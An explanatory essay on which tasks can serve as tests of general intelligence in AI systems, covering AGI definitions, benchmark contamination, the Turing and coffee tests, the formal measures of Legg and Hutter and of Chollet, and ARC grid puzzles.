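# Which Cognitive Tasks Are Adequate Tests of General Intelligence in AI Systems

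## What a test of general intelligence has to show

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system whose competence is as broad as a human's. Narrow AI, by contrast, does only one job, such as playing chess or sorting mail. Researchers have never agreed on the exact standard for AGI. Some would accept a machine that can do most paid work, while others want one that can learn any subject a person can, with about as much effort. A machine could meet one of these standards without meeting the other.

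People still disagree about whether AI has reached general intelligence, although some of the achievements they once expected to settle the question have now happened. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers. The journalist Kai Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) that Alpöge had found the proof with the AI model Claude. The mathematician Kit Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to look back on the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken them in perhaps the hardest kind of mental work. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result amazing but argued that AGI had not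 arrived, because if it had, nobody would have needed a mathematician to guide the work for months.

Two months earlier, in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) had complained of a "shell game" in which sceptics respond to each new success by saying that no one ever doubted it, then name another feat that would really impress them. The complaint is fair if the old goal was a good test, but a careful person should replace a bad one. The dispute therefore depends on what passing a given test shows.

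### Models and tests

Most of the systems in this dispute are built around a language model, a program that predicts which piece of text comes next. Given "The capital of France is", it assigns a high probability to "Paris". Training sets the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions. If the model gives "Paris" too low a probability, training adjusts the parameters slightly to raise it. Later training rewards whole answers that people or automatic checkers approve.

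The context is the text a model can use while it answers, including the question, any documents and its own working so far. A user can paste in the rules of an invented card game, which the model's training did not cover, and ask about good opening moves. This does not change the model's parameters, so the rules are gone once the conversation ends unless other software stores them and supplies them again.

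A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as five hundred algebra problems with a point for each correct final answer. Many benchmarks are public, so their questions spread across the web and into the text that later models train on. This is called contamination, and a forum post that reprints a problem with its solution is enough to cause it. A contaminated model may recall the answer instead of working it out, and the score is the same either way. The common defence is a held-out test, whose questions the examiners keep private. This defence is imperfect because testing a company's model usually means sending the questions to the company's computers.

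A model on its own only produces text. To let it act, developers wrap it in a harness, software that supplies memory, tools and a way to take actions. The same model may get a long calculation wrong when it must answer at once, but get it right when the harness lets it write and run a short program. Bennett (2025) makes a related point in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, writing the outcome as $f_3(f_2(f_1))$, where $f_1$ is the software, $f_2$ is the hardware that runs it, and $f_3$ is the environment that determines success, including the person who judges it. A change in $f_2$ or $f_3$ can alter the outcome while $f_1$ stays the same, so Bennett concludes that claims about the outcome based on the software alone are pointless. Readers can easily make this mistake when benchmark tables list only the names of models.

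A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the tasks given to the AI system. How to interpret a human score of 60% depends on whether the people were physics graduates given an afternoon each or online participants paid by the item.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. A history exam in tiny print, for example, is partly a test of eyesight. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) raise a similar concern, which they call external validity. Their example is the debate over whether "language understanding" benchmarks measure understanding. They add that psychologists have studied human intelligence for generations without agreeing on what it is, and they conclude that the field should give up AGI as its guiding goal. One can accept their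 concerns about measurement without accepting that conclusion. They compare intelligence to health, which is also contested and value-laden. A blood-pressure reading is still useful, as long as nobody treats it as a measure of health as a whole.

### From a score to an ability

Licensing bodies treat a pass on a bar exam, which lasts a couple of days, as evidence that someone can practise law for a whole career. This inference is usually sound for people, because someone who passes can almost certainly also follow a conversation, remember last week's meeting and learn a new statute. The exam doesn't test these abilities because nearly every candidate has them. A machine that passes may lack them, so its pass supports a much weaker conclusion.

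Even among people, the inference from an exam result to general competence is only statistical. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, recall that the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a single factor of general intelligence in 1904. Later psychologists found that a person's abilities in different fields correlate only somewhat and can differ widely in level. Machines have shown much wider gaps. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could do nothing else without extensive reprogramming. IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy* but missed a question about Chicago's airports that any frequent flier could have answered. Adams and colleagues wrote that moving Watson into insurance work would be like performing brain surgery on a person before each new kind of task. A current language model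 can go from insurance to poetry without reprogramming, but it is still very strong at some tasks and very weak at others, so an exam result is not enough to show that it is generally competent.

Correlation between a machine's scores on different tasks is probably not enough by itself to show general intelligence. *What is AGI?*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a hypothetical "Kludge AI" that a team builds by joining many narrow programs. More hardware would improve many of its skills at once, so its scores would rise together, much as human abilities do. But it would still be terrible at most tasks and unable to apply what it learned in one field to another.

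The essay also recounts the field's best-known mistake of this kind. In 1958 Allen Newell and colleagues wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. They later allowed that there might be a device that stands to human thought "as the wheel to the human leg", excellent at the task but uninformative about how people do it. Chess programs turned out to be devices of this kind. Anyone who now accepts or rejects research mathematics as proof of general intelligence should explain why it is or isn't different from chess.

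### Doing, learning and scope

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that every proposed test of general intelligence involves two choices. The first is whether the system must already be able to do the tasks or must be able to learn to do them. The second is scope, meaning the set of tasks that the claim of generality covers. The paper distinguishes four scopes: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, and anything important that humans can do.

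Well-known definitions occupy quite different places on this grid. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wrote theirs in 2007 as a formal theory of machine intelligence. François Chollet based his on skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much new skill a system gains for a given amount of built-in knowledge and experience. The others come from Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, OpenAI's charter, and Nils Nilsson, an early leader in AI.

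| Definition | Do or learn | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter (2007): achieving goals in a wide range of environments | Do | Anything a computer could simulate |
| Hendrycks and colleagues (2025): the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | Do | Mental tasks that humans can do |
| OpenAI's charter: outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Do | Important things that humans can do |
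| Chollet (2019): skill-acquisition efficiency | Learn | A stated set of tasks, with humans as the yardstick |
| Nilsson (2005): systems that people can teach any of thousands of jobs | Learn | Important things that humans can do |

A test of general intelligence can measure how well a system performs tasks or how well it learns new ones, and this choice determines which kinds of preparation invalidate the result. Memorising the test items invalidates both kinds of test. Practice on similar tasks is fair preparation for a test of performance, but heavy practice invalidates a test of learning, because the system starts with the skill it was meant to acquire during the test.

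Goldfeder and colleagues favour testing how well a system learns over testing what it can already do. They argue that testing abilities would require a benchmark for every task, and the list never ends, whereas learning has an obvious measure, the speed at which a system adapts to something new. But speed alone does not show whether a system learns well or was trained on something similar. They propose a standard called "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which a system meets if it can adapt to exceed humans at any human task and can also adapt to useful tasks beyond human reach, though they do not define "useful".

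Bennett also chooses learning, and counts a system as AGI if it can adapt to as wide a range of tasks as a human scientist, who must plan experiments, work out causes and decide when to explore and when to act. On Bennett's measure, system A is more adaptable than system B if A completes every task that B completes and more. The measure cannot rank two systems if each completes a task the other cannot. For example, it cannot rank a machine against a human cleaner if the machine proves theorems no person could but fails at a task every cleaner can do.

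Goldfeder and colleagues deny that human intelligence is general. They argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since an ordinary computer program plays far better. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of those, so real people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They are right about that, but this matters little for testing, because "whatever humans can do" and "whatever humans can learn" are usable scopes for a test whether or not we call them "general".

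### The Turing test and the coffee test

Alan Turing described the most famous test in 1950. In the original game, an interrogator exchanges text with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which. A machine then takes the man's place. Later researchers simplified the task to telling a machine from a person. The test is appealing because it is broad, since the interrogator may ask about anything.

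Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen, cognitive scientists then at the University of California San Diego, reported in 2025 that a language model had passed the Turing test. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* says that each interrogator chatted with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then had to pick the person. Nearly 500 people took part across the experiments. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time. The researchers also ran a version with fifteen-minute chats.

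Few people treat this result as settling the matter, and the scores may help explain why. A perfect imitation of a person would score 50%, so interrogators who chose GPT-4.5 over real people 73% of the time had a mistaken picture of how people write. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, scored 23%, slightly above the far more capable GPT-4o at 21%. The two strong models did well only with a prompt that told them to adopt a particular human persona. Without it, GPT-4.5 fell to 36%, although its knowledge and reasoning were the same. Bergen himself thinks the models won by making the kinds of mistakes people make, and that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

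Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, asked whether interrogators fail to spot the machine because its text no longer differs from human text or because they miss the differences. They collected written answers to short stories about deception, irony and misunderstanding, paired each human answer with one from a model, and had more than 3,800 people and the models themselves say which was which. They scored the judges by sensitivity, where zero means guessing. People asked to spot the AI answer scored 1.36 against GPT-4 and 0.77 against the newer GPT-5. GPT-5, judging the same kind of pairs, scored 2.09. A simple statistical model using features such as punctuation and typing errors told human answers from GPT-5's with about 92% accuracy, which shows that the answers still differed in ways people missed.

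GPT-5 was judging its own prose, in single written answers rather than live conversations. Familiarity cannot fully explain the result, because GPT-4 was worse than people at recognising GPT-4's answers. Whether a system passes a Turing test therefore depends partly on the interrogator.

The coffee test uses a physical task instead of conversation. In 2007, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak predicted that no robot would ever be able to make coffee in a house it didn't know, and in 2012 Ben Goertzel and colleagues turned his prediction into a test. The robot must enter an average American home, find the machine and the coffee, and work out what the buttons do. Goldfeder and colleagues value the test because it draws attention to how well people adapt to unfamiliar places and to the limits of language as evidence of intelligence.

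Kitchens vary, which makes it hard, but not impossible, to prepare a robot for the test by rote. MIRI's essay gives the example of Google's driverless car. A scientist of the 1960s might have taken it for AGI, but it relied on precise maps of almost every road in the country, which Google had made in advance. A well-funded team might find a similar shortcut for kitchens. Failure is ambiguous too, because a robot may understand the kitchen perfectly but have clumsy hands. The essay then discusses two harder tests, one requiring a robot to earn a university degree and the other requiring a machine to be able to take over people's jobs.

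### Five questions to ask of any test

The weaknesses of these two tests turn up again in puzzles, examinations and research problems. Five questions help to find them.

1. Is the test broad? A single task, however hard, leaves room for a wheel. Breadth also comes in several kinds: Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight senses of "generality" in machine learning, among them variety of tasks, variety of data and variety of goals, and note that most papers never say which they mean.

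2. Are the tasks new to this system? Fresh wording is not enough if the training data held the same problem in other words, and outsiders can seldom inspect that data.

3. Does the test measure learning or stored skill? A single score at the end cannot tell them apart. An examiner needs to know what the system could do beforehand, and how much instruction or practice it needed to improve.

4. Which humans set the standard, and under what conditions? Time, tools and practice all matter. So does the difference between one person and everybody: MIRI's essay doubts that any single human could pass the vocational exams for a long list of jobs, which makes "anything humans can do" a far higher bar than anything *a* human can do.

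5. Is the scoring sound? The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), who maintain a language for computer-checked proofs and its main library, ran several independent checkers on Alpöge's proof. They also confirmed that the theorem it proved was the intended one. An interrogator's verdict after five minutes of chat has nothing comparable behind it. Unfortunately the tasks that computers can check this strictly tend to be narrow, and the broad ones mostly depend on somebody's opinion.

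## The standard of learning whatever humans can learn

The learnability standard requires a generally intelligent system to be able to learn whatever humans can learn, usually with comparable effort. Testing for this requires a way to measure effort and a definite set of tasks that counts as "whatever humans can learn". Two mathematical definitions of intelligence, one that leaves humans out and one that centres on them, show how hard it is to meet both requirements.

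### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a measure of intelligence that would apply to everything from a fly to a learning algorithm. In their model, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one example, a player guesses the number of heads in a toss of two coins and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The best opening guess is one head, which is right half the time with fair coins. If the coins are biased, a good player notices after a while and changes the guess.

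An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in every environment that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, meaning the rule that picks its next action from everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is one environment, meaning the rule that sets the probability of each observation and reward.
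- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\mu$, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of that environment, which halves with every extra bit.
- $\Upsilon$ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

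The weights are necessary because there are infinitely many environments, and counting them all equally would not give a finite average. Legg and Hutter based theirs on Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but an examiner would mark 58 wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights.

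The score depends on learning as well as performance. In one of Legg and Hutter's environments, the available reward halves at every turn, so an agent that is slow to find the pattern misses most of the reward. The score does not take into account how much computing the agent uses. Legg and Hutter point out that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

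A high score would still be weak evidence that a system could learn what humans learn. Legg and Hutter work out that the chess computer Deep Blue would score below a crude program that records what has worked before and usually repeats it. Chess takes a fairly long program to describe, so it has a tiny weight, and Deep Blue scores little on other tasks. If the description took 1,000 bits, perfect chess would add at most $2^{-1000}$ to the score, a decimal point followed by about 300 zeros. Most things people bother to learn would count for similarly little. Legg and Hutter suspect that even humans might not score very highly, because much of the brain is devoted to processing information from the human senses.

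Nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly, because finding the shortest program for something requires knowing what every shorter program would output. Some of those programs run forever, and no general method can identify which. Legg and Hutter accept this because they were offering a definition rather than a test. They suggest approximating the score by generating environments at random and replacing $K$ with a measure of complexity that also counts running time. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) follows up on this suggestion. It describes the measure as "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a program can get closer and closer to the true value, but we can never know how close it is.

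The other problem is that the weights depend on the reference machine, the imaginary computer on which all these programs run. A program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. Changing the machine changes $K$ by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between the two machines. That difference matters little when compressing a long file, but here a difference of 100 bits multiplies or divides a weight by $2^{100}$. Legg and Hutter expected capable agents to keep roughly the same ranking as long as the machine was simple.

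Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that without that restriction, any rule of behaviour a computer can follow, however silly, can get almost the highest possible score. For any such rule, they construct a reference machine that gives most of the weight to one environment. That environment behaves normally while the agent follows the rule, but gives no reward forever after the first departure from it, an outcome they call "hell". AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on the original machine, can get close to the lowest on the new one. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

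The universal scale depends on somebody's decision about what counts as simple, even if we rule out machines built to favour one silly rule. We could require a natural machine, for example one that some standard machine can imitate with a short program, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that this only moves the choice to the standard machine.

### Skill-acquisition efficiency

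In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) rejects measuring intelligence without reference to humans. He argues that a measure of intelligence needs a scope, and that the tasks that matter to humans are the only scope we can meaningfully assess at present.

He objects to ordinary benchmarks because developers can make a system skilled at a task without giving it much ability to generalise. For example, a program could store every game situation it has seen together with a good move, and look up the nearest match when it meets a new one. With unlimited data, it could master any video game while hardly generalising at all. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned to, and their skill is evidence of an ability to learn. A machine may have got the same skill from its programmers or from millions of recorded games.

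Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks, taking account of priors, experience and generalisation difficulty. His formula for reaching a set level of skill, in slightly simplified notation, is:

$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T\, \theta_T \sum_{C} \Pr(C)\, \frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}} \right]$$

$T$ is a task, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and $\omega_T$ is the value we place on solving it. $C$ is a curriculum, the sequence of situations, responses and feedback that a system goes through in training. The sum covers only the curricula that bring the system to the required level, so a system that reaches that level only some of the time loses credit.

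The fraction compares lengths of programs, much as Legg and Hutter do. Start with the shortest program that solves the task.

- Priors, $P$, are the share of that program that the system already contains before training.
- Experience, $E$, is the relevant information in each training step that the system has not yet absorbed, added up over all the steps and divided by the length of the program.
- Generalisation difficulty, $GD$, is the share still missing if one has the starting system and the shortest program that handles the training situations perfectly. (Chollet's prose calls this the share that is "explained", but his formula gives the unexplained share.)

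When a program that is only good enough for the training is also good enough for the test, $GD$ is zero, and the task adds nothing to the score, however well the system does.

For example, suppose the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long. A course of ten lessons supplies 90 useful bits per lesson, and the teacher repeats the whole course ten times. Two systems start with the other 100 bits built in. The fast learner absorbs all of each lesson the first time. The slow learner absorbs 9 of each lesson's 90 bits per round, so each lesson contains 90 bits that are new to it in the first round, 81 in the second, and so on down to 9 in the tenth. These add up to 4,950 bits over the hundred lessons. A third system starts with 900 of the 1,000 bits built in and needs two lessons to learn the rest. Let $\omega_T\theta_T$ be 1, and let the generalisation difficulty for the first two systems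 be 0.5.

| System | Lessons needed | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Slow learner | 100 | 0.1 | 4.95 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Preloaded system | 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | At most 0.1 | At most 0.10 |

All three end up with enough skill to solve the task, so a final exam would not distinguish them. The fast learner scores five times as high as the slow one. The preloaded system needed the least practice, so it would rank first if we only counted lessons, but it scores no better than the slow learner because it had little left to learn. The need to account for priors is a serious problem for testing language models, because nobody can fill in the priors column for a system trained on a large part of the web.

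Chollet does not expect anyone to calculate the full formula. Its program lengths, like Legg and Hutter's, cannot be computed, and he calls it impractical to quantify prior knowledge fully. He advises giving people and machines the same tasks, fixing the level of skill in advance, and comparing how much practice each needs to reach it. The tasks should rely only on knowledge close to what humans are born with, such as simple ideas about objects, counting, geometry and goals. He designed the ARC puzzles on this plan. He also acknowledges that the values $\omega_T$ are subjective.

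ARC Prize, the organisation that runs contests on those puzzles, defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This is a strict form of the learnability standard. Chollet's formula takes an average, so success on some tasks can make up for failure on others. Under ARC Prize's definition, one skill that people can learn and the system cannot is enough to refute the claim that the system is AGI. Passing many tests makes the claim more likely but does not prove it, because other skills remain untested.

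"As efficiently" also needs defining, because a system could need fewer examples than a person but far more electricity. Chollet's formula measures efficiency in terms of information, but he lists computing, time, energy and risk as other things one might want to minimise.

### The no-free-lunch objection

Some critics say that no learner could be truly general, citing the "no free lunch" theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. According to the theorem, no learning method beats any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems, weighted equally.

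Suppose a hidden rule labels each of four cards yes or no, so there are 16 possible rules. A learner sees the labels on three cards and has to guess the fourth. Two rules still fit, and they give the last card different labels. If all 16 rules were equally likely, even the cleverest learner would be right only half the time, the same as guessing at random. A learner can do better only if some rules are more common than others and it favors the more common ones.

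Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem does not apply to their measure, because it does not weight all environments equally. Chollet adds that the tasks we meet in our universe are nothing like an even sample of all possible tasks. He thinks people learn so efficiently because of the human mind's built-in assumptions.

The theorem therefore rules out a system that learns everything well, but not one that learns whatever humans can learn. People already learn those tasks far better than chance, though this shows only that somebody can learn each task, not that one system could learn them all. Goldfeder and colleagues similarly argue that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on fewer tasks will do better. This is a good argument against requiring a system to learn everything computable, but when the scope is human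 skills, it is mostly an argument about efficiency. A specialist may well be more efficient or better at any one job, but the learnability standard requires only human-level learning, and a system can take up new tasks as they arise.

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) takes the objection further. It treats AGI as a relation between a system and four other things, never as a property of the system alone. The four are a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, how the tasks are scored, and a budget of computing, memory, data and time. On this view, a claim that a system is AGI is undefined, rather than false, if it doesn't specify these.

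The proof uses one task the system does well and one it does badly. The system can pass if only the first ever comes up, and it fails if only the second does. This is correct, but the same is true of almost any competence. We issue driving licences even though someone who drives well in Kansas may be hopeless in an Alpine snowstorm.

Majumdar's fragility theorem has more practical use. Suppose the standard lets a system fail on 5% of tasks, and there is at least one task the system cannot do. If that task grows to slightly more than 5% of the mix, the system no longer meets the standard. Majumdar describes the shift needed as "arbitrarily small", but the proof covers only shifts larger than the tolerated failure rate. A system that never failed on the original mix would still meet the standard after a 1% shift. The theorem is still a fair warning about benchmarks, because a system can score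 95% and fail at a kind of task that some users face every day.

Majumdar also proves that no computable procedure can correctly certify AGI for every possible program. Examiners can still gather good evidence about a particular system, which is all they do when they test people.

The learnability standard demands every task that humans can learn, so it needs no weights if it is applied strictly. Majumdar grants that this all-or-nothing standard is well defined, but objects that adding one very hard task could decide the result. In practice most people would forgive a few failures, and they would then have to say how much each failure counts. Majumdar also objects that "human-level" has no fixed meaning, because people differ in upbringing, education and access to tools. A clearly described human baseline answers that objection. Majumdar's results are most useful as a list of details to ask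 for when someone claims to have built AGI.

### Whether humans are general

Goldfeder and colleagues, including the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, object to the standard on different grounds, claiming that humans are specialists. Besides Magnus Carlsen's chess, they mention echolocation, which some animals do far better than we can. They also cite Moravec's paradox, in which walking feels easy to us but is hard for computers, while chess feels hard to us but is much easier for them. In their view, a task feels easy if our ancestors needed it to survive, whether or not it is simple.

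Chollet gives more evidence of the same kind. People are very good at finding a short route through a small set of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. They solve shape-packing puzzles well in two dimensions, much less well in three, and hardly at all in four. Chollet compares the mind to the human body, which evolved for running on the savanna and can also swim the English Channel, but would not survive in most of the universe.

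Demis Hassabis replies that a brain with enough time, memory and data could learn anything computable, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk agrees. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Hassabis is comparing the brain to a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. They answer that it is "far from an obvious fact" that the brain is even approximately like this.

The most sweeping argument on each side is weak. With enough time and paper, a person could carry out every step of a chess program by hand and produce moves good enough to beat Magnus Carlsen. In that sense people can run any program, but so could a 1980s home computer with unlimited memory. If this were enough for general intelligence, we would have had AGI for decades. Learning is harder because the learner has to find the right program from limited experience.

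Goldfeder and colleagues' main answer is that real people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. This is weak evidence of a limit specific to humans, because nearly all of those problems have no pattern for any learner to find. Ten yes-or-no inputs, for example, allow $2^{1024}$ different rules, more than $10^{308}$, and for nearly all of them a human or a machine could only memorise the answers one by one. Goldfeder and colleagues are right about chess and the longest-route puzzle, which are much better evidence. Both have structure that quite simple programs can exploit and people mostly cannot.

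They conclude that matching humans is too low a goal. Their standard, superhuman adaptable intelligence, requires a higher level of skill than the learnability standard but, among human tasks, covers only the important ones. A system that learned every human skill to an ordinary human level, at ordinary human speed, would meet ARC Prize's standard but not theirs. A system might still meet theirs if the only human skills it could not learn were unimportant.

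Their proposal also has a problem they criticise in tests of ability, which is that the list of possible tasks is endless. A tester who measures how fast a system adapts knows what to record but still has to choose the tasks.

### One educated adult or all of humanity

"Whatever humans can learn" can mean what one person could learn or what at least one person has learned. Goldfeder and colleagues complain that people often confuse the two. An average educated adult can plan, move about, handle objects and think abstractly. Humanity also includes surgeons, plumbers, grandmasters and mathematicians, but no one person is all of these.

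Whether advanced mathematics is a fair requirement depends on which of these we mean and on whether the system must already have the skill or only be able to learn it.

| Whose ability | Must already do it | Must be able to learn it |
|---|---|---|
| One educated adult | School mathematics, perhaps some calculus | Whatever that adult could reach with years of good teaching |
| Humanity's specialists | Research mathematics, along with medicine, law, plumbing and everything else | Research mathematics after a specialist's training, and any other field in the same way |

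A graduate examination in topology is clearly unfair under the top-left standard, because most educated adults would fail it, and clearly fair under either standard in the bottom row. Its fairness is harder to judge under the top-right standard. Many adults could probably learn a good deal of undergraduate mathematics if they had the time and a reason to. It is much less clear how many could do research, and people's answers tend to follow their views about talent.

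When ARC Prize refers to "any skill a human can" acquire, it could mean a typical human or the best one. Chollet combines the two, saying that a fair comparison should cover the tasks a typical human can learn but measure how efficiently the system reaches the skill of a human expert.

Under a standard of learning, failing a mathematics test counts against a system only if the system had teaching comparable to what people get. A research mathematician has had roughly twenty years of education, with teachers who noticed mistakes and set new exercises. The comparison should also allow for selection, because the mathematicians in the human baseline are the people who turned out to be good at mathematics and carried on. People who struggled and switched to another subject also tried to learn mathematics, but the baseline rarely includes them.

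Learning known mathematics is also different from discovering it. One student's effort is a reasonable comparison for a system that studies an existing field, but a system that has to create the field should be compared with the community that created it, perhaps over centuries. Chollet notes that people who pool their efforts over time, or use outside tools, can solve problems that no individual could.

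Passing a mathematics test is even less conclusive about general intelligence than failing one, because a system that proved the Riemann hypothesis might still be unable to do things that every educated adult finds easy.

### Measuring generality without intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose dropping the idea of intelligence and measuring generality directly. One of their reasons is that models with higher ARC scores do not reliably do better on LMArena, which ranks models by human preference, or on practical tasks such as answering questions.

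They separate three assumptions that people often make together. Generality means that a system should do well across a wide range of tasks. Stability means that some fixed set of tasks can stand in for all the others. Realism means that one underlying trait, intelligence, explains the results. They argue that evaluation needs only the first, and illustrate this with three engineers building robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains a robot for all three sports. The second treats handball and badminton as representative, and that robot fails at polo. The third looks for a single "athletic intelligence" to explain all three, but the sports make incompatible demands. The example is a little unfair, since only the first engineer clearly gets to train a robot for polo, but it shows that one can aim for breadth without believing in a hidden trait.

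In their notation a model's generality is its average performance over tasks drawn from a stated mix, $Q$:

$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}[f_M(t)]$$

Here $f_M(t)$ is the performance of model $M$ on task $t$, from 0 to 1. Two models can have the same average even if one fails only the hardest tasks and the other fails easy ones. Dhar and colleagues therefore also plot success against difficulty. They take $1/S$ as a direct measure of generality, where $S$ is how widely a model's successes are spread along the difficulty scale. A high value means the model succeeds on easy tasks and its performance declines cleanly as tasks get harder.

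This second measure can give a more capable model a lower score. Under their formula, a model that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and none beyond it gets a generality of about 3.5. One that solves every task up to difficulty 10 gets about 0.11, although it can do everything the first can and much more. The measure describes how regular a model's pattern of successes and failures is, so it is useful only alongside a separate measure of how difficult a task the model can solve.

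Difficulty is hard to define. Dhar and colleagues tie it to the resources needed to solve a task, but multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes a person several minutes and a computer almost no time. They say that organising tasks by difficulty keeps the results stable when the mix of tasks changes. That holds if the new mix only has more hard or easy tasks. If it has different tasks of the same difficulty, the results can change, so Majumdar's question about who chose the mix still needs an answer.

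Their statistical argument is still useful to test designers. The error in estimating a model's average performance has two parts. One shrinks as the number of questions per task grows, and the other shrinks only as the number of tasks grows. A test with ten thousand algebra questions is therefore a poor substitute for one that covers a hundred different kinds of task.

Dhar and colleagues showed that one can measure breadth without settling what intelligence is. But their $f_M(t)$ measures only a model's finished performance, so it leaves out how much practice the model needed. A tester could adapt the measure to the learnability standard by defining $f_M(t)$ as the skill a model reaches after a fixed amount of practice on an unfamiliar task.

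## Unfamiliar puzzles and games

Chollet published his formula in 2019 together with a set of puzzles based on the same idea, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now called ARC-AGI-1). Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising one solution doesn't help with the next.

### Grid puzzles

A puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids and one unpaired grid. The player works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to the unpaired grid. Here is a small example in the same style, with letters for red, green and blue cells and dots for black ones.

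```
Example 1                 Example 2                 Test
before       after        before       after        before
R R . . B    R R . . .    R R . . .    . . . . .    . R R R R
R R . . .    R R . . .    . . . B B    . . . B B    . . . . .
R . . G G    R . . . .    G . . B B    . . . B B    G G G . B
. . . . .    . . . . .    G . . . .    . . . . .    G G . . B
```

After the first example, the rule could be to keep the red shape, the shape in the top left corner or the largest shape. The second example rules out the first two, because a blue shape on the right survives. It also rules out keeping the longest shape, since all three are two cells long. Keeping the largest shape still fits, so the answer to the test is the green shape on its own. A player who used the rule "delete anything that is only a line" would draw the same grid, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the player found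 the intended rule.

Real puzzles have up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but combined several rules in one puzzle and added symbols whose meaning the player has to infer. If the example above had such a symbol, a red cell in one corner might mean that the surviving shape should turn red. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's technical paper on the games that came next, people take on average about 30 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds for one from ARC-AGI-2.

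The organisers describe the puzzles as easy for humans, but this doesn't mean that most people solve most of them. ARC Prize (2025) says that every ARC-AGI-2 puzzle was solved by at least two people within the permitted attempts. About nine or ten people tried each one, so a puzzle could meet this standard even if most of them failed it. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites an independent study of ARC-AGI-1, in which 1,729 online workers averaged 76% on the training puzzles and 64% on the public evaluation puzzles. Ten workers tried each evaluation puzzle, and at least one of them solved it in 99% of cases.

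Machines made slow progress on ARC-AGI-1 at first. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse, rising from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, according to Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024). Then, about five years after the test was released, OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing.

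### Games without instructions

A grid puzzle gives the player all the evidence at the start, but outside a test, people usually have to find it by trying things and seeing what happens. ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, to test this ability as well.

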